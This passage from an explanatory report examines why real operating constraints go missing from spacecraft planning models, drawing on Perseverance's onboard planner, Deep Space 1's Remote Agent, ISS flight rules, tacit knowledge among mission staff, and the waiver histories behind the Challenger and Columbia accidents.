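# Unwritten operating constraints missing from the planning models of spacecraft

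## What does a spacecraft planner know, and what makes a plan valid?

Operators control a spacecraft by sending it commands, usually in batches. A command sequence is a timed list of these commands, such as turning to a heading, warming up the camera, taking four pictures and pointing the antenna at Earth. Traditionally, people write the sequence on the ground, check it against the spacecraft's known limits and transmit it. An automated planner is software that does part of this work. Operators give it goals, and it computes which activities will achieve them, in what order and when. Some planners run on the ground, and others run on the spacecraft, where they can change the schedule without waiting for instructions from Earth.

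A planner enforces only the limits it has been given in a form it can process. Operators also follow others, including working habits and lessons from old faults that no document states. A plan can therefore pass every automatic check and still contain something an experienced operator would have stopped.

### From fixed sequences to planned activities

NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars has run under both arrangements. Until October 2023, a master sequence fixed the timing and order of its activities, naps and heating, as Parjan and Gaines (2024) explain in *In OBP We Trust*. Nobody could predict exactly how long a drive would take or how much energy it would use, so engineers padded their estimates. An earlier study of the Curiosity rover found that activities under-ran by 28 percent on average.

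On 5 October 2023 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, put an onboard planner in control. Operators now send up a file of activities with permitted time windows, limits on resources such as battery charge, and dependencies (for example, post-drive pictures must come after the drive). The planner takes the activities in order of priority, places each one in a slot that satisfies the constraints, and never undoes an earlier placement. A second program then adjusts start times as activities finish early or late. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had handled more than 400 plans over more than 700 Martian days, revising its schedule about 16 times a day. The rover acts on those revisions without waiting for anyone on Earth to look at them.

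*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes how the mission designed its ground scheduler around the same core algorithm as the onboard scheduler, so that operators could predict what the onboard version would do with a given plan. However, the prediction won't account for a limit that is missing from the inputs.

### Flight rules

A flight rule is a documented limit, or a decision agreed in advance, that governs how people may operate a spacecraft. Keyser (1974), in *Apollo Experience Report*, describes mission rules as agreements among managers, crews, flight controllers and contractors on what to do when something goes wrong. When engineers could not satisfy a constraint by changing the mission design, they wrote a rule to keep the crew and controllers within it. About 80 percent of the problems in flight during Apollo had a documented response. Controllers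 solved the other 20 percent with the same reasoning that had produced the rules, and a planner given only the rules does not have that reasoning. Keyser thought solving problems this way was less desirable because it left little or no time to test the answer in simulation.

For robotic missions, the rules look more like a list of known quirks. JPL's *FRESH* is a program that checks command sequences against flight rules. According to the account that comes with it, the rules cover problems that engineers found in development and did not fully fix, oddities they accepted as they were, and other ways operators do not want to run the vehicle. A mission may have hundreds or thousands of these rules. Nearly all of them, at least in part, forbid sending command X in condition Y, sending it with certain arguments in that condition, or sending it within a certain number of seconds of command Z.

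### The domain model

Flight rules are written in prose for human readers, so a planner needs a domain model, which is a formal description of activities, states, resources and the constraints among them. The Remote Agent, software that NASA put in control of its Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999, provides a well-documented example. The Remote Agent's planner was the first AI planner to run on a spacecraft's own flight processor.

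*Planning in Interplanetary Space* (Jónsson, Morris and colleagues, 2000) describes a planner that modeled the spacecraft with 18 state variables, including what the engine was doing and which way the craft pointed. Each variable had a timeline, and a plan filled the timelines with blocks called tokens, each with a start, an end and some parameters. The model did not distinguish actions from states, so "turn from A to B" and "hold at B" were both tokens.

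Constraints tied the tokens together. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, give their general form, which comes to this:

> Whenever an activity A is in the plan, some activity B must be there too, standing in the time relation R to A.

Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, reproduce a real one from Deep Space 1. It concerns the schedule of the ion engine, which is either thrusting or idle, and its purpose is to leave no gaps between the two. Here "meets" means that one interval ends at the exact moment the other begins:

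> for every x: Idle(x) → there is a y with Thrust(y) and meets(x, y)
>
> for every x: Idle(x) → there is a z with Thrust(z) and meets(z, x)

So every idle period must have a thrusting period immediately before and after it. A plan with no idle periods satisfies the constraint trivially. A constraint may also offer alternatives, and a plan has to satisfy only one of them.

The planner then builds a plan by repairing flaws, which are requirements the plan does not yet meet. Suppose the goal is to thrust in direction B. The model requires the craft to point at B for as long as it thrusts, so the planner adds a token for pointing at B. Something must come before that token on the attitude timeline, so the planner adds a turn from A to B. That turn requires an earlier period of pointing at A, which may already be there as the initial state. The planner keeps resolving flaws, backtracking when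 it reaches a dead end, until the plan is good enough to execute. One plan that Jónsson and colleagues report had 154 tokens and 232 constraints.

### Valid plans and safe plans

On Deep Space 1, a plan was good enough to execute if its times did not contradict each other, every token had the companions the model required, and every parameter other than a start or end time had a single definite value. Jónsson and colleagues prove that their basic procedure is sound, meaning that any plan it returns passes this test, and complete, meaning that it can find a valid plan if one exists. The flown version gave up the guarantee of completeness to gain speed. Both results are about the model and do not establish that it describes the spacecraft correctly.

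A *valid plan* satisfies every constraint in the domain model, while a *safe plan* would not harm the real spacecraft, whatever the domain model contains. According to Smith and colleagues, getting from a valid plan towards a safe one requires that the planner enforce the model, the model entail the accepted requirements, and the requirements be complete and correct. They tested the first two conditions extensively with automatic plan checks. For the third, they relied on spacecraft engineers reading the requirements in English, and they say those requirements might have been incomplete.

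A planning model whose limits are too cautious rejects some safe plans as invalid, and the mission loses some science. A model can also have a *missing constraint*, a real limit on safe operation that it lacks for whatever reason. It then accepts as valid plans that could do damage.

A missing interaction is harder to notice than a missing activity. In the Remote Agent's language, a plan could not include an activity that the model did not describe. If the modelers forgot the camera, the spacecraft would take no pictures, and somebody would soon notice. But two activities that the model did describe could occur together unless a constraint kept them apart, so leaving out an interaction could let the planner schedule a combination that should have been forbidden.

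### One rule, from hazard report to planning tool

Constraints pass through several people before they reach planning software. *Constraint and Flight Rule Management for Space Mission Operations* (Barreiro, Chachere and colleagues) reproduces the documents for a small example about the crew's amateur radios on the International Space Station (ISS). In this example, people planned the crew's day using software but no autonomous planner, though a rule would have to take the same route to reach one.

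Flight rule B15-24 requires the crew to deactivate the amateur radios during all station spacewalks, for two reasons. The first is the hazard of radio irradiation of the station's Russian segment, covered in a February 2005 hazard report, which requires the crew to switch off one amateur set, the Sputnik-SM, during spacewalks. The second is interference with spacesuit radios. Engineering analyses found that amateur transmissions could degrade the voice link to a Russian suit by up to 47.2 decibels, a factor of roughly 50,000 in power, and the radio links of the American suits by up to 23.8 decibels.

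The planners who build the crew's timeline work from a different document. In it, the constraint is a five-minute activity in which the crew switches off two named radio models before any spacewalk and before Russian vehicle events, and the rationale is shortened to one line about possible frequency interference. Finally, a flight controller who knows the planning software reads the constraint and manually configures the software to flag it.

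The rationale no longer includes the irradiation hazard. An engineer who fixed the interference with a better filter, and who read only the scheduling constraint, could reasonably conclude that the switch-off was no longer needed, although the hazard report would still require it for the Sputnik-SM.

The scheduling constraint also differs logically from the flight rule, which requires the radios to stay off throughout the spacewalk. Translated literally into the Remote Agent's form, the constraint would say only that if a plan includes a spacewalk, a radio switch-off must come before it. A plan with a switch-off at nine, a spacewalk starting at ten and an amateur-radio session at noon, while the spacewalk is still under way, would satisfy that. A faithful version would require the spacewalk to fall within an interval when the radios are off. Crew and controllers would be unlikely to make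 this mistake because they know why the radios are switched off.

### What the documents leave out

The radio rule is one of many. Barreiro and colleagues report that, for a typical six-month period, the station's flight control team managed about 1,000 generic flight rules, 100 flight-specific rules, 300 planning ground rules and constraints, and 100 crew scheduling constraints. The team wrote them in Microsoft Word and circulated them by email. Different groups maintained overlapping constraints in separate documents, and a change in one did not always reach the others.

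Encoding even one rule takes judgment. In *Real-time monitoring of ECLSS flight rules*, Bell, Kortenkamp and Zaientz translated by hand a station rule for deciding when a smoke detector is dirty. Their program combined two voltages from the detector with a constant that engineers had found by experiment, then averaged the result over time. If the average was between 40 and 50 percent of the trip level, the crew had to service the detector. If it was higher, the detector had to be switched off. The rule called for a "sustained" reading, a word that a controller can interpret but that had to be turned into a definite averaging period for the program.

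The most important omission, though, is the reasons for the constraints. According to Barreiro and colleagues, constraint documents generally leave out their origins, their relation to other documents, and the full rationale of each party that had a say in them. Without that context, staff have trouble judging a constraint when conditions change. Keyser describes an Apollo 11 rule that shows how much can go missing. Flight controllers at first wanted continuous telemetry from the lunar module during its descent. The crew thought voice contact was enough between 50,000 and 20,000 feet, and did not want to commit to turning the craft to keep its antenna in view. Simulations led to a compromise in which the ground needed only enough data for each decision to continue. The published rule is a table of mission phases and actions: abort if telemetry fails early in the powered descent, and continue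 if it fails near the surface.

To manage the station's constraints, NASA developed a prototype called ConFRM, the Constraint and Flight Rule Management system. It gave each constraint a history, a comment thread, a place for rationale, and links to hazard reports and related constraints, so that changing one constraint would bring up a list of others that might need changing. Authors could also attach a formal activity model, which the system was to export directly to planning tools, replacing configuration by hand. When Barreiro and colleagues wrote, they had prototyped each feature but not yet combined them, and a preliminary version was due in September 2010. ConFRM could report gaps that someone had already recorded, such as a limit marked "to be determined" or a link to a constraint that did not exist yet, but it could not detect a limit that nobody had mentioned in the database.

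### Four ways for a constraint to be missing or wrong

When a valid plan turns out to be unsafe, the fault in the model can have one of four histories.

A constraint that nobody has written down is an *unwritten constraint* if operators follow it or know of it, and an unknown one if nobody has discovered it yet. The station team had a formal category, the workaround, for practices that make up for a system's failure to behave as designed. But when a controller learns on shift that a device misbehaves in some mode, the controller knows a real limit that a planner can't use until people have recorded and encoded it.

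Some constraints are written down but left out of the planning model, often deliberately. JPL expects its checker to clear most rules automatically and leave about 20 to 50 for people, typically because the rule depends on a condition that is easy for a person to judge but laborious to program, such as whether something unusual happened to the spacecraft that day. Perseverance's onboard planner also has such rules by design. Its testers resolved 57 anomalies before the first release, and Parjan and Gaines report that the team either fixed the software or adopted a workaround, such as a new flight rule for operators.

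A constraint can be missing from a model because someone encoded it wrongly. The planner language on Deep Space 1 could not express every rule directly, so the modellers sometimes split one fairly obvious constraint into several that were meant to have the same effect together. Feather and Smith thought the risk of error was real enough that they rewrote some of the original constraints as single constraints in a more flexible language and checked finished plans against them.

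An encoded constraint can be correct when written and later become out of date. For example, the scheduling constraint for the amateur radios names two radio models. If the crew installed a third, the tool would still call for the original two. A waiver, a formal decision to accept a departure from a rule, can also make the encoded rule out of date.

This report is mainly about the constraints that nobody wrote down, which are easily confused with the other three kinds. All four look the same in the planner's output, because in every case the plan passes and the limit is not enforced. Only a search of the documents can tell them apart, and with some 1,500 constraints spread over several books, a controller who doesn't find a rule may simply have missed it. The distinction matters because a programmer or an editor can fix the problem when the rule is in the book, but an unwritten rule has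 to come from someone who knows it and realises that it is worth mentioning.

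## Why do some operating constraints never get written down?

Some limits are hard to put into words. Others stay unwritten because nobody asked about them, because the paperwork takes too long, or because they seem too obvious to mention. Someone building a domain model may need only a few good questions to recover a limit that nobody had asked about, but even a long interview may not recover one that the person who knows it can't put into words.

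### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." He gave the example of recognising a face, which people can do without being able to say which features they used. Polanyi thought that all skilled work, including science, depends on such knowledge. If he was right, no book of flight rules will ever hold everything a flight controller knows. But a planner needs particular constraints, and Polanyi's argument doesn't show that any given constraint can't be written down.

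The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge according to what keeps people from stating it. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, because they are guarding it, don't realise others lack it, or have never had a reason to explain it. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body. A physicist can write equations for balancing a bicycle, but they don't help the rider. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and newcomers pick it up only by taking part. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which depends on local conventions about who gives way.

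The International Space Station has an example of each. For *Best Practices for Organizational Resilience in the International Space Station (ISS) Program*, Holbrook, Nemeth and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 of the station's staff, including astronauts, flight directors, planners and engineers. NASA published the study in June 2025, but the team did the interviews the winter before delivering it in September 2017, so it describes the station at that time. People did the planning, as they did for the amateur radios.

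One interviewee in flight operations had learned to distrust ground controllers who said that a job such as rebooting a server would have "no impact", because a closer look might show that it would cut off command and telemetry. This constraint is relational knowledge that can be written in one sentence (that server must not be rebooted while anyone needs to command the station), and a planner could enforce it.

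Other interviewees said they could hear fatigue in an astronaut's voice and breathing. Flight controllers follow several voice channels at once, with no formal training in doing so. Hearing fatigue is about as close as mission control comes to somatic knowledge, and controllers might struggle to explain how they can tell. But a planner could still use their judgement that the crew is tired as an input to an ordinary constraint. An astronaut's voice can also mislead controllers. When water flooded an astronaut's helmet during a spacewalk in July 2013, he sounded so calm that they did not realise how much danger he was in. Operators of an uncrewed probe have no crew to listen to, so less of what they know should be somatic.

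Collective knowledge is harder to encode. Sometimes so many changes hit a day's timeline that the station's staff stop adjusting it step by step and rebuild the whole plan. One interviewee said the group makes this decision together, largely from instinct and experience of how bad the day will get. Somebody could write down a fixed threshold, such as ten changes, but it would not reflect the group's judgment, which probably varies with who is on duty and what else is happening. Without any limit, though, an automated planner could make twenty small changes in a morning, each valid, and leave the crew with a timeline nobody can follow.

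Of these three examples, only the replanning decision would be really difficult to turn into a constraint. In The Planetary Society's *How NASA remembers—and forgets* (2025), an interviewer asked Janet Vertesi, a Princeton sociologist who has studied NASA's robotic missions for about 20 years, whether some experience is fundamentally impossible to codify. She was not sure that anything specific sets tacit knowledge apart from other knowledge. She thinks the difficulty lies in relevance and interpretation. People cannot tell in advance which of a thousand details will matter, so they don't know what to write down. Instructions also depend on background knowledge that the writer and reader share. For example, "brush your teeth" does not specify a toothbrush rather than a hairbrush. A new engineer already has much of this background knowledge, but a planner has only what somebody has encoded.

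### How much experts leave out

Experts leave things out even when trying to pass on what they know. With years of practice, a skill becomes automatic and its steps blend together, so the expert stops noticing them. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) cites research in a variety of fields suggesting that experts often omit critical information about their judgments and decisions.

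*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measures this for one operation, the cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon opens a blocked airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it in 2010. They then interviewed the same experts using cognitive task analysis, a structured method for drawing out the knowledge and decisions behind a skill. They drew up a reference list of 46 steps with the help of three more surgeons and checked the transcripts against it.

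While teaching, the experts left out on average 51 percent of the 27 actions, 71 percent of the 14 items of clinical knowledge and 73 percent of the 5 decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13 percent of the time. In the interviews, which were designed to elicit the steps, they recalled 20 of the 46 unaided and 31 after prompting, so about a third were still missing.

These figures cover three people and one procedure, and the decision figure is based on five items. The scoring could overstate or understate omissions. Because the researchers worked from transcripts, a step that a surgeon demonstrated without comment would presumably count as an omission. But surgeons also supplied the reference list, so a step that none of them mentioned could not count as missing.

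Surgeons are an imperfect stand-in for flight controllers, so we shouldn't assume that controllers leave out half of what they do because these surgeons did. Surgeons' skill is partly manual, and they often work from memory. Controllers follow written procedures, talk to each other constantly, and rehearse in simulations that can include up to 40 malfunctions in seven hours, so they get a lot of practice at saying what they are doing. Programmers might be a closer match, since, like controllers, they work at a screen on a system they know through its outputs.

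The result for decisions may transfer better to controllers, because much of their work is deciding which rule applies. Controllers may also do worse than the surgeons, because the surgeons were listing things to do, whereas most flight rules forbid something. An operator who never sends a certain command while the heater is on has no step to remember, and may think of the rule only when someone else is about to break it.

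### Informal practice in mission teams

The station study, which NASA's ISS Program requested after the helmet incident, shows these omissions in practice. Holbrook and colleagues interviewed staff, watched four spacewalks, and reviewed documents and a recording of a management meeting. Branch heads helped to find the interviewees, which may have favoured some views over others. The team used resilience engineering, a school of safety research that studies how organisations adapt to surprise, and acknowledged that a different framework might have produced different findings.

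One program office employee who was interviewed kept a running PowerPoint file of lessons learned. Another interviewee described a task that took two hours although planners had scheduled 30 minutes for it. The formal anomaly system did not suit that sort of problem, so the crew would put a note on the plan for the flight control team. The corrected duration belongs in the domain model, but it will not get there unless somebody transfers it from that day's plan.

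An interviewee who saw protecting the crew from overwork as part of the job described being told to make a plan happen while knowing "it's not going to be OK". Such a plan may well meet every written constraint on crew time. A safety official said that most of the helmet investigation was spent finding out what the spacewalk team actually did, and that management had no idea.

The helmet incident also shows how a constraint can go unstated when someone already suspects it. After a spacewalk on 9 July 2013, the crew found water in Luca Parmitano's helmet. They blamed a leaking drink bag, and the ground team agreed. One flight controller was bothered that nobody knew for certain where the water had come from, but did not file a formal report because it could mean days of investigation, would delay the next spacewalk, and would probably turn out to be a false alarm. A week later Parmitano went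 out again and water covered his eyes and nose. Defense Media Network's *A Narrative Around the Details* puts the amount in the helmet at about 1.5 litres.

It would have been easy to write a constraint against scheduling another spacewalk in this suit until somebody had found the source of the water. Without it, an automated planner would have scheduled the second spacewalk just as the people did. The controller easily described the worry afterwards, but had stayed quiet at the time because of the consequences of speaking up.

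The next meeting, at which managers approved the second spacewalk, didn't make speaking up any easier either. Holbrook and colleagues analysed the transcript and counted 26 closed questions and one open one. The chair asked all but one of them. When people invited questions, nobody had any. Other interviewees said that some colleagues avoid going on the record because they might not want to be brutally honest there, and that newcomers hesitate to speak up. A knowledge engineer who records interviews for a planning model could encounter the same reluctance.

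On robotic missions, teams pass on much of this knowledge through stories. Vertesi describes an engineer who can fix a fault because, years earlier, the person who trained them happened to mention a similar one over lunch. She says this kind of storytelling was crucial to the Mars Exploration Rovers, Cassini at Saturn and Galileo at Jupiter. In her view, a team that loses the stories has inherited something it does not understand. She has also worked with a group planning an interstellar probe that would take 50 years to arrive, by which time its builders would have retired or died.

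Her book *Shaping Science* compares two exploration teams that worked at the same time and shared some members. Those members behaved differently in each team, sometimes on the same day, depending on how the team was organised. If that extends to what people volunteer, an engineer might mention a limit in one mission's meetings and keep quiet about it in another's. A list of constraints would then depend on where somebody asked as well as whom they asked.

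### Assumptions that nobody recognises

The flight controller in July 2013 at least knew there was something to worry about, but that December the station's controllers ran into a constraint that nobody could have told them about. A valve stuck in one of the two external cooling loops, and the ammonia in the loop became far too cold. Controllers responded with actions planned in advance, some of which, according to Defense Media Network, stopped the flow of water through a heat exchanger between the ammonia loop and the station's internal water loop. The exchanger nearly froze. If it had ruptured, ammonia could have entered the cabin.

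Investigators traced the error to a design-phase assumption that the right configuration would protect the exchanger from cold ammonia. An engineer who led the inquiry told Holbrook and colleagues that the design requirement had been to bypass and isolate the exchanger, when it should have been to isolate it thermally and verify the result. People had carried out the response, but the lesson also applied to software, and the investigation led to changes in both the station's procedures and its automatic recovery steps.

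This constraint was unknown rather than unwritten. Interviewing the controllers more carefully beforehand would not have revealed it, because they believed the opposite. A planner whose model contained the approved response would also have relied on their false assumption, which nothing in the model would have marked as an assumption.

### The lessons-learned database

Since the 1990s, NASA has recorded lessons in the Lessons Learned Information System, an online database meant for the whole agency. In mid-2001, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed all 192 of NASA's program and project managers about it. GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001) reports 115 usable replies. Of the respondents, 27 percent had not heard of the database before the survey. Only 23 percent had submitted a lesson in the previous two years, and 17.5 percent had ever applied one they found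 there. They learned mainly from engineering reviews, briefings and informal talks with colleagues. Some said managers were reluctant to share failures for fear of looking incompetent.

The quality of the entries was another problem. The follow-up report, GAO's *NASA* (2002), found more than 900 lessons in the database and no process for checking whether they were still current. One official said reviewing them took about two weeks. NASA spent about $135,000 designing a replacement and then cancelled the project.

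Little had changed ten years later. NASA's Office of Inspector General surveyed the managers of 28 projects launched between 2005 and 2011 for its *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012). Sixteen had used the database, six of them had found it useful, and twelve had contributed to it. From 2005 to 2010, JPL submitted 71 lessons, while the Johnson Space Center, home of the station's mission control, submitted six. Funding does not seem to explain which centers contributed most. Between 2008 and 2010, the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 for this work, some of it for agency-wide activities, and submitted five lessons. JPL received $70,000 and submitted 35.

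The auditors partly blamed policy. Earlier rules required managers to record lessons throughout a project, but from 2007 they had to do so only at the end. By then the manager who had learned something might have moved on. One manager told the auditors that writing up lessons was "essentially unfunded scope" and that teams disband quickly after launch.

These figures are weaker evidence about operating constraints than they first appear. The respondents managed projects and may not have operated spacecraft. Johnson's staff may have recorded more than the six lessons entered, because GAO noted in 2002 that the station program had its own official lessons database. One manager told the Inspector General's auditors that the project had applied its lessons to the next satellite in the series but left them out of the database because they would be no use to anyone else. That was reasonable for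 a general database, but a planner for one family of spacecraft needs the limits that apply only to that family, and would have to get them from the project's own records or its people.

NASA has since changed its approach. After the 2012 audit, its chief engineer promised to appoint a chief knowledge officer, and the agency now has one. NASA calls its current strategy federated and says that the context in which people gain knowledge should shape how the agency later uses it. NASA's *Sustaining Knowledge Through Transitions* (2025) sensibly advises teams to draw out ideas from everyone in a meeting and distribute good notes afterwards, which is the opposite of what happened at the spacewalk meeting in 2013.

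Many of the people who had this knowledge have left. NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA's Plan to Land on the Moon* quotes NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, on the departure of more than 4,000 civil servants in 2025. The agency has said it will resume hiring, and it is recruiting technical staff for two-year terms that can become permanent. In the station interviews, an engineering manager was already worried about how to train people who would hold his job for three or four years instead of ten or more.

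Nobody has shown that these departures caused NASA to lose knowledge of any particular operating constraint. GAO's *NASA* (2026) found that only two of the agency's 18 major projects in development had reported a schedule delay in the past year, but those projects are still building and testing their designs, so forgotten knowledge about operating a spacecraft would not show up in their schedules.

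### Unwritten, or written somewhere else?

The evidence also allows a more mundane explanation, that most of this knowledge is written down somewhere and people can't find it or don't look. A station safety official told Holbrook and colleagues that the information is usually there but people don't use it until something bad happens. Another said that letters interpreting the requirements were "everywhere" and that finding the right one depended on long-serving colleagues. Defense Media Network describes case studies on every significant anomaly in the station's history, and recordings of most of the conversations between the crew and the ground. If that archive contains the constraints, the experts' role is to help people find them, and a better search tool could do much of their work.

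One flight operations employee took a position between the two: "It's all documented, it's just a matter of knowing the cues." The response to a fault may be documented, while recognising the fault in time depends on experience. A planner would then have the right rule but no way to tell when to apply it, which in practice is little better than not having the rule. Searching the archive will not help if nobody ever described the cues.

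The surveys and interviews mostly collected opinions about documentation, and opinions can't settle the matter. A direct test would start with cases in which an operator objected to a plan that had passed its checks. Someone outside the team would then search the flight rules, anomaly reports, letters and recordings for the constraint behind each objection. If the searcher usually found it, the knowledge was explicit but scattered, and the remedy would be better indexing and encoding.

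Where the search failed, the operator would write the constraint down, and a controller from another team would apply it to new plans. If the operator and the controller objected to the same plans, the constraint had been easy enough to state, but the mission had never collected it. If they disagreed, the written version might lack something the operator knew, or the operator might be applying the constraint inconsistently. The team could check for inconsistency by showing the operator some of the same plans again a few weeks later.

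## What happens to a written rule when it is waived?

Managers sometimes waive a written rule because a part doesn't meet its requirement or a limit blocks something the mission needs. The rule stays in the rulebook, but the reasons and conditions for the exception go into a separate record or aren't written down. A planner that has only the rule, or only the fact that it no longer applies, lacks part of what the operators know. Two well-documented examples come from the Space Shuttle, where people made the decisions without an automated planner.

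### Who can waive a requirement

NASA's two terms for formal permission not to meet a requirement, deviation and waiver, differ only in timing. Its software engineering handbook defines a deviation as a release from a requirement that is not yet under configuration control, the formal process for changing an approved baseline. A waiver is a release from a requirement already under that control.

NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021) sets out the current procedure for relief from safety requirements and is in force until 21 December 2026. The agency's chief of safety and mission assurance can grant relief, but delegates most decisions to the safety authority of each program or project. The chief keeps the decision in areas such as planetary protection, orbital debris, nuclear flight safety and rating spacecraft for human crews.

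A waiver request must identify the requirement, describe and justify the departure from it, and explain how the risk to the crew, the mission and the public would change. It must also list other measures for managing the risk and give the safety authority's view of the technical case. If human safety is at stake, the people taking the risk, or their official spokesperson, must formally agree to it. The waiver takes effect only after the appropriate authorities have approved the request and accepted any added risk.

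The procedure sets no maximum duration for a waiver and no fixed schedule for reviewing it. The request must state "when and whether" the project will comply, so a waiver can be permanent.

The waiver process is shorter for requirements that a project sets for itself. NASA's Ames Research Center tells staff to seek approval from within the project or from the official who has decision authority over it. A robotic mission's flight rules would often be requirements of this kind, so the people who approve an exception may work closely with those who want it.

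Waiving a design requirement means accepting that the hardware lacks some property, such as a working backup, on every flight until somebody changes the hardware. Setting aside a flight rule during operations permits an action on a particular occasion, after which the rule should apply again. In a domain model, setting aside a flight rule relaxes a constraint, while a design waiver may require a new one, because hardware without a backup may need gentler treatment. The Shuttle's booster joints had both kinds of waiver.

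### The booster joints

The Shuttle's solid rocket boosters were made of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. Tests in 1977 showed that pressure at ignition opened the joints slightly, although the designers had expected it to close them, and that the backup ring could lose contact with the metal.

In December 1982, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center reclassified the joint from Criticality 1R, where R stands for redundant, to Criticality 1. Under the new classification, failure of the first ring alone could cause the loss of the vehicle and crew. The shuttle program required such a system to survive one failure, so the joint needed a waiver. Headquarters signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch.

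Several managers thought they were accepting a smaller risk than the waiver described, because they believed the backup would work unless the joint's dimensions fell at the worst end of their tolerances. The Commission did not find this caveat in the waiver or in the Critical Items List, NASA's register of components whose failure could be disastrous. It was an unwritten condition of the approval, and some of Marshall's own engineers disputed it.

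The managers' reasoning also left out temperature. In 1985 Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, tested how well an O-ring followed the metal as a joint opened. At 100 degrees Fahrenheit the ring stayed in contact. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it still had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Challenger's joints were at about 31 degrees when it launched on 28 January 1986. The launch director told the Commission that he would have expected a 53-degree limit in the launch commit criteria, which controllers use to decide whether to launch, and that he would have obeyed it.

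The operational waivers began with a different joint, between the booster and its nozzle. In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint that had flown in April. The first O-ring had never sealed, and hot gas had eroded the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint on the next flight and all later ones. Under Marshall's 1980 definition, a constraint held until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next vehicle. Mulloy described a weaker requirement to the Commission, that the team present its latest data at the flight readiness review and show that the damage was within its experience.

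Mulloy then waived the constraint for six consecutive flights before Challenger's, but there is no record of a waiver for Challenger's. The senior managers responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers, although NASA's problem-reporting rules required Marshall to tell the program office. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, and on 23 January 1986 Marshall's staff marked it closed. Mulloy testified that this was an error, that the constraint still applied, and that the error had kept it out of Challenger's readiness review. But the main review took place on 15 January, eight days before the problem was marked closed.

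The joint that failed was a field joint, which connects two booster segments, and Marshall's report on field-joint erosion listed no launch constraint. Enforcing the nozzle constraint would have delayed Challenger's launch, but engineers might have fixed the nozzle and then launched on another cold day. Preventing that launch would have required the missing temperature limit.

### The backlog before Columbia

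When NASA lost Columbia in 2003, its Critical Items List contained 5,396 hazards, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003). Of these, 4,222 were Criticality 1 or 1R, and 3,233 of that group, about three quarters, had waivers. More than 36 percent of the waivers had gone ten years without a review. Only the most expert users could search the waiver section of the database effectively.

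Columbia broke up because foam from its fuel tank had damaged its wing, so these figures are better evidence about NASA's record-keeping than about the cause of the accident. They also overstate the number of current risks. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reports that a two-year review cut the number of waivers from nearly 6,000 to about 500. The larger figure covered waivers of all engineering and safety requirements. Many of the discarded waivers were duplicates or concerned parts that NASA had redesigned or no longer flew. Nobody had removed them when the hardware changed, and managers had to search through thousands of irrelevant waivers to find the ones that still mattered.

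The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that only an independent technical authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, be able to waive the Shuttle's technical standards. NASA later set up technical authorities across its spaceflight programs, and its *Technical Authority FAQs* describes this as implementing the Board's recommendation.

### How an exception becomes normal

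The sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed an influential explanation of the Challenger decisions, the normalization of deviance, in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as a process in which departures from norms become ingrained in an organization.

The O-ring record shows how this could work. The designers had expected no erosion. After the second Shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring by 0.053 inches. They later calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most and showed in a laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Readiness reviewers accepted flights on that margin of about 5 percent. Then, on an April 1985 flight, the primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches. Marshall blamed the leak check, raised its test pressure and kept flying.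 At each step, people compared the damage with what they had already accepted rather than with the original expectation of no damage.

This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Vaughan was looking for misconduct, but Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her finding that the apparent violations, including the use of waivers, were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules".

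But many of the people involved never saw the erosion as normal. In 1977 a Marshall engineer, Leon Ray, called leaving the joint unchanged "unacceptable". In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his vice president that a similar failure in a field joint could kill the crew. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals. Marshall also broke at least one rule by not reporting the launch constraint. The Commission put more weight on Marshall's habit of containing its problems and on Thiokol's wish to accommodate a major customer. If so, the objections were clear enough, but managers kept them from the people who needed to hear them.

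Boisjoly's testimony partly supports Vaughan, however. He said that laboratory results had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly" within the range of earlier experience, so even a leading dissenter had accepted some erosion. Her account seems to explain why flights continued through 1985 better than it explains why senior managers never heard of the constraint. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same drift in NASA's treatment of foam strikes, but Vaughan was one of the experts it drew on, so its finding is not fully independent confirmation.

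Either explanation would cause trouble for a domain modeler. If the engineers' judgment had drifted, they might in good faith have told a modeler in 1984 that 0.090 inches of erosion was acceptable. If managers were containing the objections, the answer would have depended on whom the modeler asked.

### Two ways to encode a waiver wrongly

Consider an invented flight rule for an invented orbiter:

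> Never run the transmitter and the camera heater at the same time.

The rule forbids running the two devices at the same time because together they can pull the battery voltage too low. During a cold season, the camera gets dangerously cold in long transmissions, so the team waives the rule until 30 June. The waiver lets the devices overlap for up to ten minutes if the battery is at least 80 percent charged when the overlap begins. The engineers chose these limits after a test in which the battery, starting at 80 percent, held its voltage for 15 minutes.

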